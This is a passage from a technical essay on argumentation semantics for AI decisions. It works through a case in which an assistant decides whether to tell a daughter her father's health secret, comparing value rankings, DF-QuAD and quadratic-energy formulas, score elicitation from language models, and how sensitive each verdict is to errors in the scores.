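With the right labels, the assistant keeps the man's secret under either ranking. E and H share a value, so no audience can block E's attack on H.

Now suppose the model labels E as autonomy. The mistake is understandable, because E is the argument that the assistant can protect the man *without telling her*, and the last three words concern his wishes. For an audience that ranks health first, H's value now ranks above those of both its attackers. The attacks from C and E both fail, H defeats C, and the assistant tells the daughter, even though all the sentences and arrows are the same as before.

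The next table shows the grounded extension when all labels are correct and in each case where exactly one is wrong, assuming health and autonomy are the only possible labels.

| Labels | Health ranked first | Autonomy ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | {C, E}: keep quiet | {C, E}: keep quiet |
| E labelled autonomy | {H, E}: tell her | {C, E}: keep quiet |
| H labelled autonomy | {C, E}: keep quiet | {E}: no decision |
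| C labelled health | {C, E}: keep quiet | {C, E}: keep quiet |

If the model labels H with the value autonomy, E's attack on H fails for an audience that ranks autonomy first. H and C then defeat each other, and only E is left.

A single wrong label reverses the verdict for one audience, leaves another without a decision, and otherwise changes nothing. The outcome here depends on whether E and H have the same label. If the model had labeled both as autonomy, both audiences would still keep the secret.

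A wrong label is harder to notice than a wrong fact. Anyone who knows the family can correct the model if it invents the detail that the daughter is a nurse. But if it wrongly labels E as autonomy, E is still true and reads well, no record contradicts the label, and a reviewer might agree with it. The error also has no effect for an audience that ranks autonomy first, so a developer who tested only that ranking would miss it.

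The accepted set {H, E} includes both an argument and its attacker. This is only a reason to look again, because a value-based framework properly produces such sets whenever an audience overrides a one-way attack. A more direct check is to change each label in turn, rerun the semantics, and show a person the labels whose change alters the verdict. Here, the person would have to look at the labels of E and H.

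### Who ranks the values

#### The model

The easiest source for the ranking is the model that wrote the arguments, but a model may not have one stable ranking. Nair and Wang inferred rankings in two ways. For short answers, they had models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, with a set of values attached to each action. They then rated the values with an algorithm designed for team games, in which a value gains points when the model chooses the action it is attached to. For long answers, they asked models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of the model's own preferences, and ranked a value higher the earlier it tended to appear.

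The two rankings had little in common. The table gives correlations for answers with ten arguments, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column compares long answers that the same model gave to the same prompts.

| Instruction-tuned model | Short against long answers | Long answers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 |
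| Qwen2 72B | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Some of this is probably measurement noise. The position of an argument is a rough guide to preference, especially because the prompt also told models to put the arguments for their favoured action first. The models are now old, and the larger ones were more consistent. Single choices can also be fairly stable. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, three models kept about 92.5% of their choices when the order of the options was switched. But a value-based framework needs a ranking, and these results suggest that the ranking could depend on how the developer asks for it.

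In one of Nair and Wang's examples, which resembles the case, a computer technician finds illegal content on a client's machine and wonders whether to report it. In short answers, Llama 3 8B consistently chose to respect the client's privacy, its second-highest value overall. In long answers, it often gave several arguments for reporting, such as preventing harm to others, before it mentioned privacy. A developer could therefore get different value rankings from the same model, depending on the length of its answers.

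Even if a model's ranking of values were stable, it would be unclear whose values it reflected. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), on allocating transplants, warns that a model's behaviour may reflect quirks of training or its developer's assumptions rather than the values of the people affected. When the model ranks the values, the verdict is effectively the model's own moral judgment, worked out by a formal rule.

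#### The user

If a user ranks the values, the verdict shows what follows from their priorities, given these arguments and labels. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose dialogues for obtaining such rankings. In one of their examples, a person argues from the right to life and the assistant raises a woman's right to choose. The person answers that the right to life takes precedence, and the assistant asks why. Their paper is a research plan, not a working system, but the formal tools for this kind of exchange exist. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, allow arguments for preferring one argument over another, so people can dispute the ranking itself within the framework.

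The formal step has an advantage here because a value-based semantics applies whatever ranking it receives. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge 345 high-stakes dilemmas from the viewpoint of a described character. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when the character felt the pull of both sides but put one first, but only 24% of the time when the character endorsed both equally and the right answer was "ambiguous". The models were also somewhat harder to steer towards one value over another where they already had strong preferences. With the formal semantics, if the user doesn't rank health against autonomy, and H and C are the only arguments, the result is an empty set, which correctly represents being torn.

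*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments in which people accepted arguments according to how important they considered the values promoted, regardless of which arguments they saw as attacking which. A user who puts health first might therefore accept H because it promotes health, and be surprised that E defeats it.

It also isn't obvious who the user is. The man might put autonomy first, while his daughter, who may have set up the assistant, might put health first. If the labels are correct, the verdict is the same with either ordering, but the developer can't know that in advance.

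#### An institution

A care provider, a professional body or a legislature could set the ranking of values for everyone. Morgan and Wyner trace this idea to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who described judges as guided by the values that the legislature seeks to protect. The verdict then follows from the institution's policy, and people can hold the institution responsible for the ranking. But the verdict may go against what the man himself would choose.

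However, a plain ranking is a crude way to write a policy. If health outranks autonomy, an argument from autonomy can never defeat one from health, however small the benefit to health. Few care providers would accept that. They would more likely put autonomy first in general and health first when a life is in immediate danger. McKinlay and colleagues allow this by using contexts, where a more specific context overrides a general one. Someone must still decide whether a man who has stopped taking his blood-pressure drugs is in immediate danger, and in an automated system the model may again make that decision.

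A developer could avoid choosing a ranking by running the semantics for all of them and reporting which ones lead to which verdict. The number of strict rankings grows from two for two values to 3,628,800 for ten, and Morgan and Wyner note that finding out whether any audience accepts an argument is computationally hard even in quite restricted frameworks. Checking every ranking would be easy for a graph as small as this one. With the correct labels, the developer would report that both audiences keep the secret. With E mislabelled, the developer would report that people who put health first should tell the daughter and people who put autonomy first should not. That looks like an ordinary moral disagreement, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the label.

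## How the semantics turns scores into a verdict

Once the graph has its arrows and base scores, only arithmetic remains. A program begins with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works up to the root. In the case of the man and his daughter, it starts with C and E, then computes H, then R. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that the computation for a graph without cycles grows in proportion to the graph's size. If H and C attacked each other, the program couldn't compute either strength first and would have to adjust both repeatedly until they settled. ArgLLM avoids this problem because its graphs are trees, which have no cycles.

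### DF-QuAD

Antonio Rago and three colleagues published DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", in 2016. According to *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018), an earlier algorithm, QuAD, could behave discontinuously, so a tiny change in one score could make an argument's strength jump.

For each argument, DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all its attackers into one number, and those of all its supporters into another. If the arguments on one side have final strengths $s_1, \dots, s_n$, their combined strength is

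$$v = 1 - (1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)\cdots(1 - s_n),$$

and a side with no arguments has strength 0. Two supporters with strengths 0.4 and 0.5 therefore count as much as one with 0.7, because $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The formula is the same as the one for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It treats two versions of the same point as independent too, so a model that makes a 0.5 argument twice gets 0.75 for it.

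The second step shifts the base score $\tau(a)$ by the difference between the attack $v^-$ and the support $v^+$:

$$\sigma(a) = \begin{cases} \tau(a)\,\bigl(1 - (v^- - v^+)\bigr) & \text{if } v^- \ge v^+, \\ \tau(a) + (1 - \tau(a))\,(v^+ - v^-) & \text{if } v^+ > v^-. \end{cases}$$

When attack is stronger than support, the score falls from the base score by a fraction of that base score equal to the difference between attack and support. When support is stronger, the score rises from the base score by the difference multiplied by the distance between the base score and 1.

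In the case, the calculation has two steps:

- E attacks H with strength 0.5 and nothing supports H, so $\sigma(H) = 0.8 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.40$.
- C attacks R with strength 0.7 and H now supports it with only 0.40, so $\sigma(R) = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.35$.

R is below 0.5, so the assistant keeps the man's secret.

### Quadratic energy

Nico Potyka proposed quadratic energy in 2018. It adds up the strengths on each side and subtracts, which gives a quantity called the energy:

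$$d(a) = \sum_{\text{supporters}} \sigma(b) \; - \sum_{\text{attackers}} \sigma(b).$$

The energy can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The semantics squares it and converts it into a share between 0 and 1, $h = d^2/(1 + d^2)$. It then applies this share as DF-QuAD applies its difference, so a negative energy removes the share $h$ of the base score and a positive one closes the share $h$ of the distance to 1. The result simplifies to

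$$\sigma(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tau(a)}{1 + d(a)^2} & \text{if } d(a) \le 0, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1 - \tau(a)}{1 + d(a)^2} & \text{if } d(a) > 0. \end{cases}$$

Squaring shrinks small differences. An energy of 0.1 moves an argument by about 1% of the available distance, whereas the same difference in DF-QuAD would move it by 10%. A single attacker can remove at most half of an argument's base score, even if the attacker's strength is 1. In DF-QuAD, an attacker of that strength would reduce an unsupported argument to 0.

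The case now comes out closer:

- H has energy −0.5, so $\sigma(H) = 0.8/1.25 = 0.64$.
- R has energy $0.64 - 0.7 = -0.06$, so $\sigma(R) = 0.5/1.0036 \approx 0.498$.

The assistant still keeps quiet, but by a narrow margin. The same arguments and scores produce both 0.498 and 0.35, but a reader who took these numbers for probabilities would think the assistant was almost undecided in the first case and fairly confident in the second.

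### When the two disagree

Both semantics reach the same verdict with E at 0.5. With other scores for E they may not.

| E's score | H under DF-QuAD | R under DF-QuAD | H under quadratic energy | R under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.55, tell | 0.80 | 0.505, tell |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.51, tell | 0.79 | 0.504, tell |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45, keep quiet | 0.75 | 0.501, tell |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35, keep quiet | 0.64 | 0.498, keep quiet |
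| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.19, keep quiet | 0.44 | 0.469, keep quiet |

The assistant tells the daughter only if H ends up stronger than C, which sets an exact limit on E's score, $e$. Under DF-QuAD, $0.8(1 - e)$ must exceed 0.7, so $e$ must be below 0.125. Under quadratic energy, $0.8/(1 + e^2)$ must exceed 0.7, so $e$ must be below $\sqrt{1/7} \approx 0.378$. If $e$ is between 0.125 and about 0.378, the assistant tells the daughter under quadratic energy but keeps quiet under DF-QuAD.

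A score in that range is quite plausible. E undercuts H without contradicting it, so a scorer that measures how well E refutes H might reasonably return 0.25. The developer's choice of formula, probably made long before this case arose, would then determine whether the daughter finds out.

The position of E also matters. If E attacked R directly, as it could in MArgE, H would keep its 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, C and E would have a combined strength of $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, and R would rise from 0.35 to 0.475. Under quadratic energy, their strengths would add up to 1.2, and R would fall from 0.498 to 0.431. Moving E would therefore make the case against telling her look weaker under DF-QuAD and stronger under quadratic energy.

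On factual claims, the choice of semantics has made little difference to accuracy. Freedman and colleagues ran ArgLLM with both semantics, and with a neutral root at depth 2, the accuracies differed by at most 4 percentage points for any model and set of claims. The two semantics may still give different verdicts on individual claims, since they can make the same number of mistakes on different ones.

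Researchers who prefer one semantics usually argue from counterexamples, and Alfano and colleagues give some against both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. In DF-QuAD, a side reaches full strength as soon as it contains one argument with strength 1, and further arguments add nothing. A hundred attackers and one supporter, all with strength 1, therefore cancel out and leave the target at its base score. This could easily matter in practice if a scorer gives round, high numbers. Quadratic energy has no such ceiling, but it depends only on the difference between the supporters' total strength and the attackers'. If all arguments have strength 1, two attackers with no supporters have the same effect as 102 attackers with 100 supporters. Alfano and colleagues think an almost even split should leave the target nearly unchanged, and they propose new semantics with that property.

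They also compare the semantics against twelve principles from the literature. Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve, while DF-QuAD fails several. One of these, weakening, requires an argument with more attack than support to end up below its base score, and DF-QuAD violates it in the example with two certain attackers. This is a reason to prefer quadratic energy when scores are extreme. But the principles are about consistency, and most of them allow both semantics' treatment of the case. None of the principles determines how far a phone call to the doctor should weaken the reason for telling the daughter.

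### The root's own score

With a neutral root, one supporter of strength $s$ and one attacker of strength $a$, both branches of the DF-QuAD formula reduce to

$$\sigma(R) = 0.5 + \frac{s - a}{2}.$$

R ends above 0.5 exactly when $s > a$, so the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments is stronger. The same is true of quadratic energy, because the sign of the energy determines which way R moves. This explains why Freedman and colleagues found identical accuracies for the two semantics at depth 1 with a neutral root, in all 22 combinations of model and claim set.

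At this depth, the semantics compares two numbers that a model supplied. An unopposed argument wins however weak it is. If the model generated a supporter with a score of 0.05 and returned N/A when prompted for an attacker, R would end at 0.525 and the assistant would tell the daughter.

The semantics also needs a rule for ties. ArgLLM accepts a claim only if its strength is above 0.5, whereas Han and colleagues also accept a strength of exactly 0.5. Models often give round scores, so H and C might both get 0.8 in a graph without E, which would leave the claim at exactly 0.5. The verdict would then be to keep the secret under ArgLLM's rule and to reveal it under Han and colleagues' rule. The tie rule hardly matters for a factual claim, but for an action it amounts to a moral default, so someone should choose it deliberately.

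Instead of using a neutral root, a system can have the model score the claim or action before any arguments come in. The Kepler example from the first section seems to have done this. With a neutral root, a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70 would put the claim at only 0.575, but DF-QuAD gives the reported 0.75 if the claim started at about 0.7. Most of the apparent confidence in the verdict would then have come from the model's initial score, with the two arguments adding about 0.05.

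A high root score also makes the verdict harder to overturn. Let the root start at $b > 0.5$, and let the attack exceed the support by $g$. DF-QuAD gives $\sigma(R) = b(1 - g)$, which falls to 0.5 when

$$g = 1 - \frac{1}{2b}.$$

The attack has to exceed the support by more than this to bring R below 0.5. For quadratic energy, where $\sigma(R) = b/(1 + g^2)$, the corresponding gap is $\sqrt{2b - 1}$.

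| Root's base score | Gap to overcome, DF-QuAD | Gap to overcome, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

In the case, the gap under DF-QuAD is 0.30, between C at 0.7 and the weakened H at 0.40. If the model had given R, "the assistant should tell the daughter", a starting score of 0.8, R would end at $0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.56$ and the assistant would tell her. Any starting score above about 0.714 gives the same verdict. Under quadratic energy the gap is only 0.06, and a starting score of 0.51 is enough. If R started at 0.8, C couldn't prevail under quadratic energy even without H, because R would still end at about 0.54.

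Scoring the root helps with factual claims. In the experiments of Freedman and colleagues, GPT-4o at depth 1 judged medical claims with 74% accuracy when the root was neutral and 83% when it had scored the root itself. But asking the same model for its confidence in each claim, without any arguments, gave 82%. Han and colleagues built a related system that predicts outcomes such as who won a debate. Its accuracy fell from 78.41% to 74.75% when they replaced its scored root with a neutral one.

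These gains depend on the model's first opinion being informative, and the daughter's case has no answer key to check that against. Scoring the root in an ethical case gives the model's unargued moral opinion a large and rather hidden weight. A neutral root therefore seems the better default, even though it makes the verdict more sensitive to the other scores.

Work on decisions between several options often takes this approach. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) give each option its own root, fix every root's base score at 0.5 and choose the option with the highest final strength. In their example, a robot has to choose how fast to feed a patient. Six arguments concern things like boredom, the risk of difficulty swallowing, and time with a visiting niece. With every base score at 0.5, the quadratic energy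 semantics gives "slow" a final strength of 0.5 and "fast" 0.505, so the robot feeds the patient quickly. If the base scores reflect a user who cares most about safety and least about enjoyment, "slow" gets 0.54 and "fast" 0.45. The rule ignores the size of the difference, so 0.005 is enough to decide the pace in the first case, just as 0.09 is in the second.

### Why a program does the calculation

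The arithmetic above is simple enough that a system might leave it to the language model. Several experiments are relevant to that choice, but none has tested models on computing DF-QuAD or quadratic energy from a graph with given scores.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely models reproduce the rankings given by QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. The study used 19 debates from the site DebatePedia, with about 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. People had already drawn the argument graphs for both. The researchers gave every argument a base score of 0.5, computed its final strength with QuAD and ranked the arguments by strength. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, then ranked the same arguments after seeing only their texts, in order.

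Spearman's correlation measured agreement, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain prompt, the average was 0.11 on both collections. The best method gave the models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and reached 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The models did worse on longer debates. With the best method, they averaged 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 on the one with 33, and 0.33 on the one with 39.

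These results are limited evidence of how well the models calculate, because the models first had to work out which arguments attacked or supported which. They could also take the quality of the arguments into account, whereas QuAD with uniform scores ignores content, so some of the disagreement may reflect good judgment by the models. The models tested are old by now.

*ArgGYM* is a more recent and more direct test. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) give the model everything it needs in symbolic form, including premises, rules, conflicts and preferences, and a program checks the answer. The test has 1,440 problems in twelve kinds, and most use grounded semantics. In one kind, the model must determine which claims are accepted. In others, it must find why a claim fails or change the rules so that a claim succeeds. Deveci and colleagues recomputed the correct answers for the acceptance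 problems with a second, independent program, which agreed every time.

The best of 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B 29.0%. The test didn't include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, which might well do better. Many wrong answers were nearly right. On the acceptance problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got only 34.2% completely right. Qwen3.5-27B got 72.5% completely right on the first five of fifteen levels and 10.0% on the last five, while its partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5.

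Because the steps depend on one another, a model that misjudged only the status of E might still get the verdict wrong. Training helps more with some kinds of problem than others. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the checking program's results as rewards, and its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from problems that involve changing the rules. On problems that involve analysing a given situation, the rate rose from 16.4% to 26.6%.

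A current model would very likely calculate R correctly, since a tree with four nodes is much easier than the problems in *ArgGYM*. But it might not give the same answer every time. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a program with a model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, at finding structural defects such as missing fields and cycles in argument graphs. The model found nearly all the planted defects, but it also objected to 9.8% of 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It took a median of 2.8 seconds, against about a millisecond for the program. Computing strengths is a different task, but a program is just as repeatable at it because DF-QuAD is deterministic, as *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes. Ready-made software exists, such as Attractor, a Java library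 that *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) introduced.

A model that sees the sentences may also weigh them again. Han and colleagues compared several ways of reaching a verdict from the same stored arguments. A program that applied a version of DF-QuAD with weighted arrows predicted 78.41% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 75.07% for a language model that received the same graph, scores and starting opinion, and 73.92% for one that received only the texts of the arguments. Han and colleagues asked the model for a judgment, not a calculation, so it may be able to do the sums, but the lower figures show that giving it the graph and the scores doesn't make its verdict follow from them. If the assistant's developer wants the 0.7 on the man's request to have a definite effect that anyone can trace and that always counts against telling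 the daughter, a program has to apply the formula.

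## Where the scores come from and how much error a verdict can bear

The formulas specify what effect the 0.7 on the man's request has, but they give no reason for scoring it 0.7 rather than 0.4. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies argumentation semantics to online discussions, describes the choice of starting strengths as critical but underexplored. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) notes that the field has no standard way of deriving starting strengths from the structure of an argument. In systems built on language models, the usual solution is to prompt the model for a score.

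### Asking a model for a score

ArgLLM's scoring prompt shows the model one argument and the statement it supports or attacks. It asks for the model's confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement. It tells the model to consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is correct and truthful. The prompt then describes the answer as the likelihood that the argument is valid, and recommends moderate numbers when in doubt.

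The prompt therefore combines credence and importance in one number, although C's 0.7 can only measure importance. It also pairs E with H, so the model has to judge how well "telling his doctor protects him without telling her" refutes "her knowing protects him". Because E is only an undercut, a model that follows the instructions closely may well give it a low score.

Other base scores have a clearer meaning. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* has an example about buying or selling stocks on the advice of experts, in which each expert's track record determines the weight:

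$$\frac{t + t'}{t + t' + f + f'}.$$

Here $t$ and $f$ count how often the expert was right and wrong, and $t'$ and $f'$ are extra counts that set the weight of an expert with no record. With one extra count of each kind, an expert who was right 7 times out of 10 gets 8/12, or about 0.67. Anyone can check that number against the expert's record, but there is no comparable record of how often a request for silence rightly outweighed a risk to health.

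*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) states that the strengths in its system are comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities. In its reference implementation, the agent that writes an argument also gives it its base score. In ArgLLM, too, the same model writes and scores each argument, so it may overlook the same flaw both times. Jin and colleagues separate the two jobs in ARGORA, where the experts write the arguments and the coordinating model scores them.

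### How well direct prompting works

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared direct prompting with three other ways of scoring ArgLLM's arguments. Each of the others has the model generate ten samples and measures how much they differ:

- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and treats the model as less certain the more evenly they spread across the groups.
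- Eccentricity converts the similarities between samples into positions in space and measures their average distance from the centre.
- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, uses a second model to judge how strongly the samples imply or contradict each other.

The tests covered 36 configurations, combining three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini), three sets of 500 factual claims, graphs of depth 1 and 2, and roots that were either neutral or scored by the model. Direct prompting had the best accuracy in 25 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method in the other 11.

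| Method | Configurations with the best accuracy | Configurations with the best Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 25 | 18 |
| LUQ | 10 | 9 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 | 7 |
| Eccentricity | 1 | 2 |

(The accuracy column adds up to 37 because of a tie. Semantic entropy needs a model's internal probabilities, so it couldn't run with GPT-4o-mini.) Some gaps were large. With GPT-4o-mini on the TruthfulQA claims, at depth 2 with a neutral root, direct prompting reached 76.4% and the next best method 61.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that comparing meanings gets harder as texts get longer and more contentious. The sampling methods also have a simpler problem here. A model might write ten different arguments for a claim because there are ten good ones, in which case their variety isn't evidence against any of them.

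The models were small, each configuration ran only once, and the best of the four methods can still be poor. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a claim's final strength and its truth, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. With Gemma 2 on medical claims, direct prompting scored between 0.297 and 0.353. Its verdicts were right slightly more often than chance, but its final strengths were worse probability estimates than a constant 0.5.

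Larger and newer models have problems with stated confidence too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models how confident they were in their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence correctly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

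All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The closest evidence for moral arguments comes from ratings of argument quality. *ArgBench* (2026) analysed the errors of three open-weight models, including when they rated arguments as low, average or high on qualities such as rhetoric. The models erred mainly because they reasoned incompletely, struggled with emotional language or failed to follow instructions. Trouble with emotional language could easily affect an argument like C if the model writes it as a plea.

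### Training a scorer through the semantics

A developer can train a model to give scores that lead to correct verdicts, instead of prompting an off-the-shelf one. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* does this for factual claims, using Qwen3-8B as the main model. Its graphs have depth 1, a neutral root, and any number of supporters and attackers. The verdict is False if the claim's final strength is at most 1/3, True if it is at least 2/3, and Uncertain in between.

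The scorer is a language model with a small extra network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. In the first of two training phases, the extra network learns to imitate the scores that the untrained model gives when prompted. The second phase uses a target $v$ for each claim, which is 1 if the claim is true, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 if it is false, but no target scores for individual arguments. The program scores all the arguments about a claim, applies DF-QuAD to get the claim's final strength $\sigma$, and computes the error $(\sigma - v)^2$. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each base score would alter the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

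Suppose a true claim has one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.5. Its final strength is 0.55 and the error is about 0.20. The derivative of the error is −0.45 for the supporter's score and +0.45 for the attacker's, so training raises the supporter's score and lowers the attacker's by equal amounts, even if the attacker is a fair objection.

Two optional terms partly counteract this. One penalises differences between the scores of paraphrases, and the other requires scores to follow a given ranking of arguments from strong to weak. GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases and the ranked arguments, and the researchers kept a ranking only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced it twice.

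During reinforcement learning, the generator writes several sets of arguments for the same claim, and training favours the sets that score higher. A set scores 100 points if it puts the claim's final strength in the correct band, and fewer the further the strength falls from that band. For a true claim, a final strength of 0.5 scores 50 points and a final strength of 0 scores −100.

The systems were tested on 750 claims split almost evenly among the three labels, and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking collection AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC figures give each label equal weight. Each figure in the table is the best for its row, and the two columns may come from different versions of a system.

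| System | Evenly split claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained | 0.659 | 0.485 |
| Arguments with prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments with a trained scorer | 0.677 | 0.471 |
| Trained generator with prompted scores | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Trained generator and trained scorer | 0.668 | 0.468 |

Training the scorer helped much more than training the generator, and training both was no better than training the scorer alone. The best argumentative system beat the best direct one on the evenly split claims and lost on AVeriTeC, but the confidence intervals overlap widely in both comparisons, so the two approaches are about equally accurate. With Gemma 4 as the underlying model, the direct answers scored higher on both sets, 0.524 to 0.517 and 0.444 to 0.404.

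An argument's score varies with its wording, which matters for anyone who relies on a single score. When untrained Qwen3-8B scored paraphrases of the same argument, the variance was 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the most consistent trained scorer, the variance was 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. That scorer also agreed better with the expected rankings, with a correlation of 0.944 against 0.878 for the untrained model. But the scorer that reached 0.677 on the evenly split claims had a correlation of only 0.709, so it produced better verdicts than the untrained model but ranked arguments less well. One possible explanation is that the scorer sees the claim along with each argument and can learn to give higher scores to arguments that support claims that look true. Its base scores would then partly contain the verdict they are supposed to explain.

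This method doesn't transfer easily to ethics, because it needs the right answer to every training claim. The researchers removed statements of opinion from the evenly split set, partly by searching for the word "should". A developer could train the scorer on an ethics committee's verdicts, but it would then learn whatever scores reproduce those verdicts.

### Taking the scores from a user's preferences

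Civit and colleagues get base scores by having the user rank the arguments, with ties allowed, and mark each step down the ranking as "preferred" or "much preferred". The developer sets the top and bottom scores and how much larger a "much preferred" step is. A formula then spaces the scores between these limits. In their feeding example, the user much prefers the two arguments about safety to the two about relaxation, and prefers the two about relaxation to the two about enjoyment. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, and "much preferred" steps three times the size of "preferred" ones, the safety arguments each score 0.8, the relaxation arguments 0.35 and the enjoyment arguments 0.2.

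Ranking arguments is easier than choosing numbers, and the scores then reflect the priorities of an identifiable person. Civit and colleagues found that the ranking mostly determined the robot's decision, but that the developer's settings sometimes reversed it. Such settings can also reverse the decision in the case of the man and his daughter. Suppose a user ranks H above C and C above E, as in the stipulated scores, with equal steps. With limits of 0.8 and 0.5, the scores are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5. DF-QuAD reduces H to 0.40, so C wins and the assistant keeps quiet. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. H falls only to 0.64, which beats C, and the assistant tells the daughter. With a top score of 0.8, the verdict changes when the bottom score is about 0.31, a number the user never chose and may not know exists.

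### The largest error a verdict survives

Nobody can say exactly what the scores should be, so it helps to know how wrong they can be before the verdict changes. The stability radius is the largest amount by which all the base scores can be off at once with the verdict still guaranteed to stay the same.

When the arguments form a tree, a program doesn't have to try every combination of errors, because raising a given score can move the root's strength in only one direction. Under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, raising an argument's base score never lowers its own final strength, a stronger supporter never lowers its target's strength, and a stronger attacker never raises it. Each argument in a tree has only one path to the root, so it counts either for the root or against it, whatever the other scores are.

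If every score may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the root is therefore strongest when all the arguments that count for it are $\varepsilon$ higher and all those that count against it are $\varepsilon$ lower. It is weakest when these shifts are reversed, and every other combination of errors gives a strength in between. A graph with 36 scored arguments, the most that MArgE produces at depth 2, has about 69 billion combinations in which every score is raised or lowered by $\varepsilon$, but only these two need checking. If the root is currently below 0.5, only the combination that makes it strongest can change the verdict. The program can increase $\varepsilon$ until the root reaches 0.5 under that combination, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.

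In the case, H counts for telling the daughter, and C and E count against it. The unfavourable corner for the current verdict has H at $0.8 + \varepsilon$, C at $0.7 - \varepsilon$ and E at $0.5 - \varepsilon$. The root is neutral by design, so its score has no error. Under DF-QuAD the verdict changes when the weakened H equals C:

$$(0.8 + \varepsilon)(0.5 + \varepsilon) = 0.7 - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon^2 + 2.3\,\varepsilon - 0.3 = 0.$$

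The positive solution is $\varepsilon \approx 0.124$. If all three scores are within 0.12 of their correct values, the assistant is right to keep quiet, provided that the arguments, arrows and formula are also correct.

This shortcut fails if strengthening an argument would raise the root's score along one path and lower it along another. For example, if the man's request for silence also covered his doctor, E might attack C as well as H. Raising E's score would then weaken both C and H, which are on opposite sides, and whether R's score rose or fell would depend on the scores of C and H.

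The radius assumes the worst, namely that every error favours the same side. If the errors are independent random noise, they partly cancel. Write $h$, $c$ and $e$ for the three base scores. The margin $h(1-e) - c$ is −0.30, and if each score has noise with standard deviation $s$, the margin's standard deviation is approximately

$$s\sqrt{(1-e)^2 + h^2 + 1} \approx 1.37\,s.$$

This first-order estimate ignores products of errors and the limits at 0 and 1. If the noise is roughly normal, it reverses the verdict about 1.5% of the time when $s = 0.1$ and about 14% of the time when $s = 0.2$. At the paraphrase variances measured for Qwen3-8B, the chance of a reversal would be about 3% for the untrained scorer and 0.1% for the most consistent trained one.

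The same calculations for quadratic energy give very different results.

| Change in the scores | Needed to reverse the verdict, DF-QuAD | Needed to reverse the verdict, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | no score is high enough | above 0.875 |
| C alone | below 0.40 | below 0.64 |
| E alone | below 0.125 | below 0.378 |
| All three at once | error above 0.124 | error above 0.026 |

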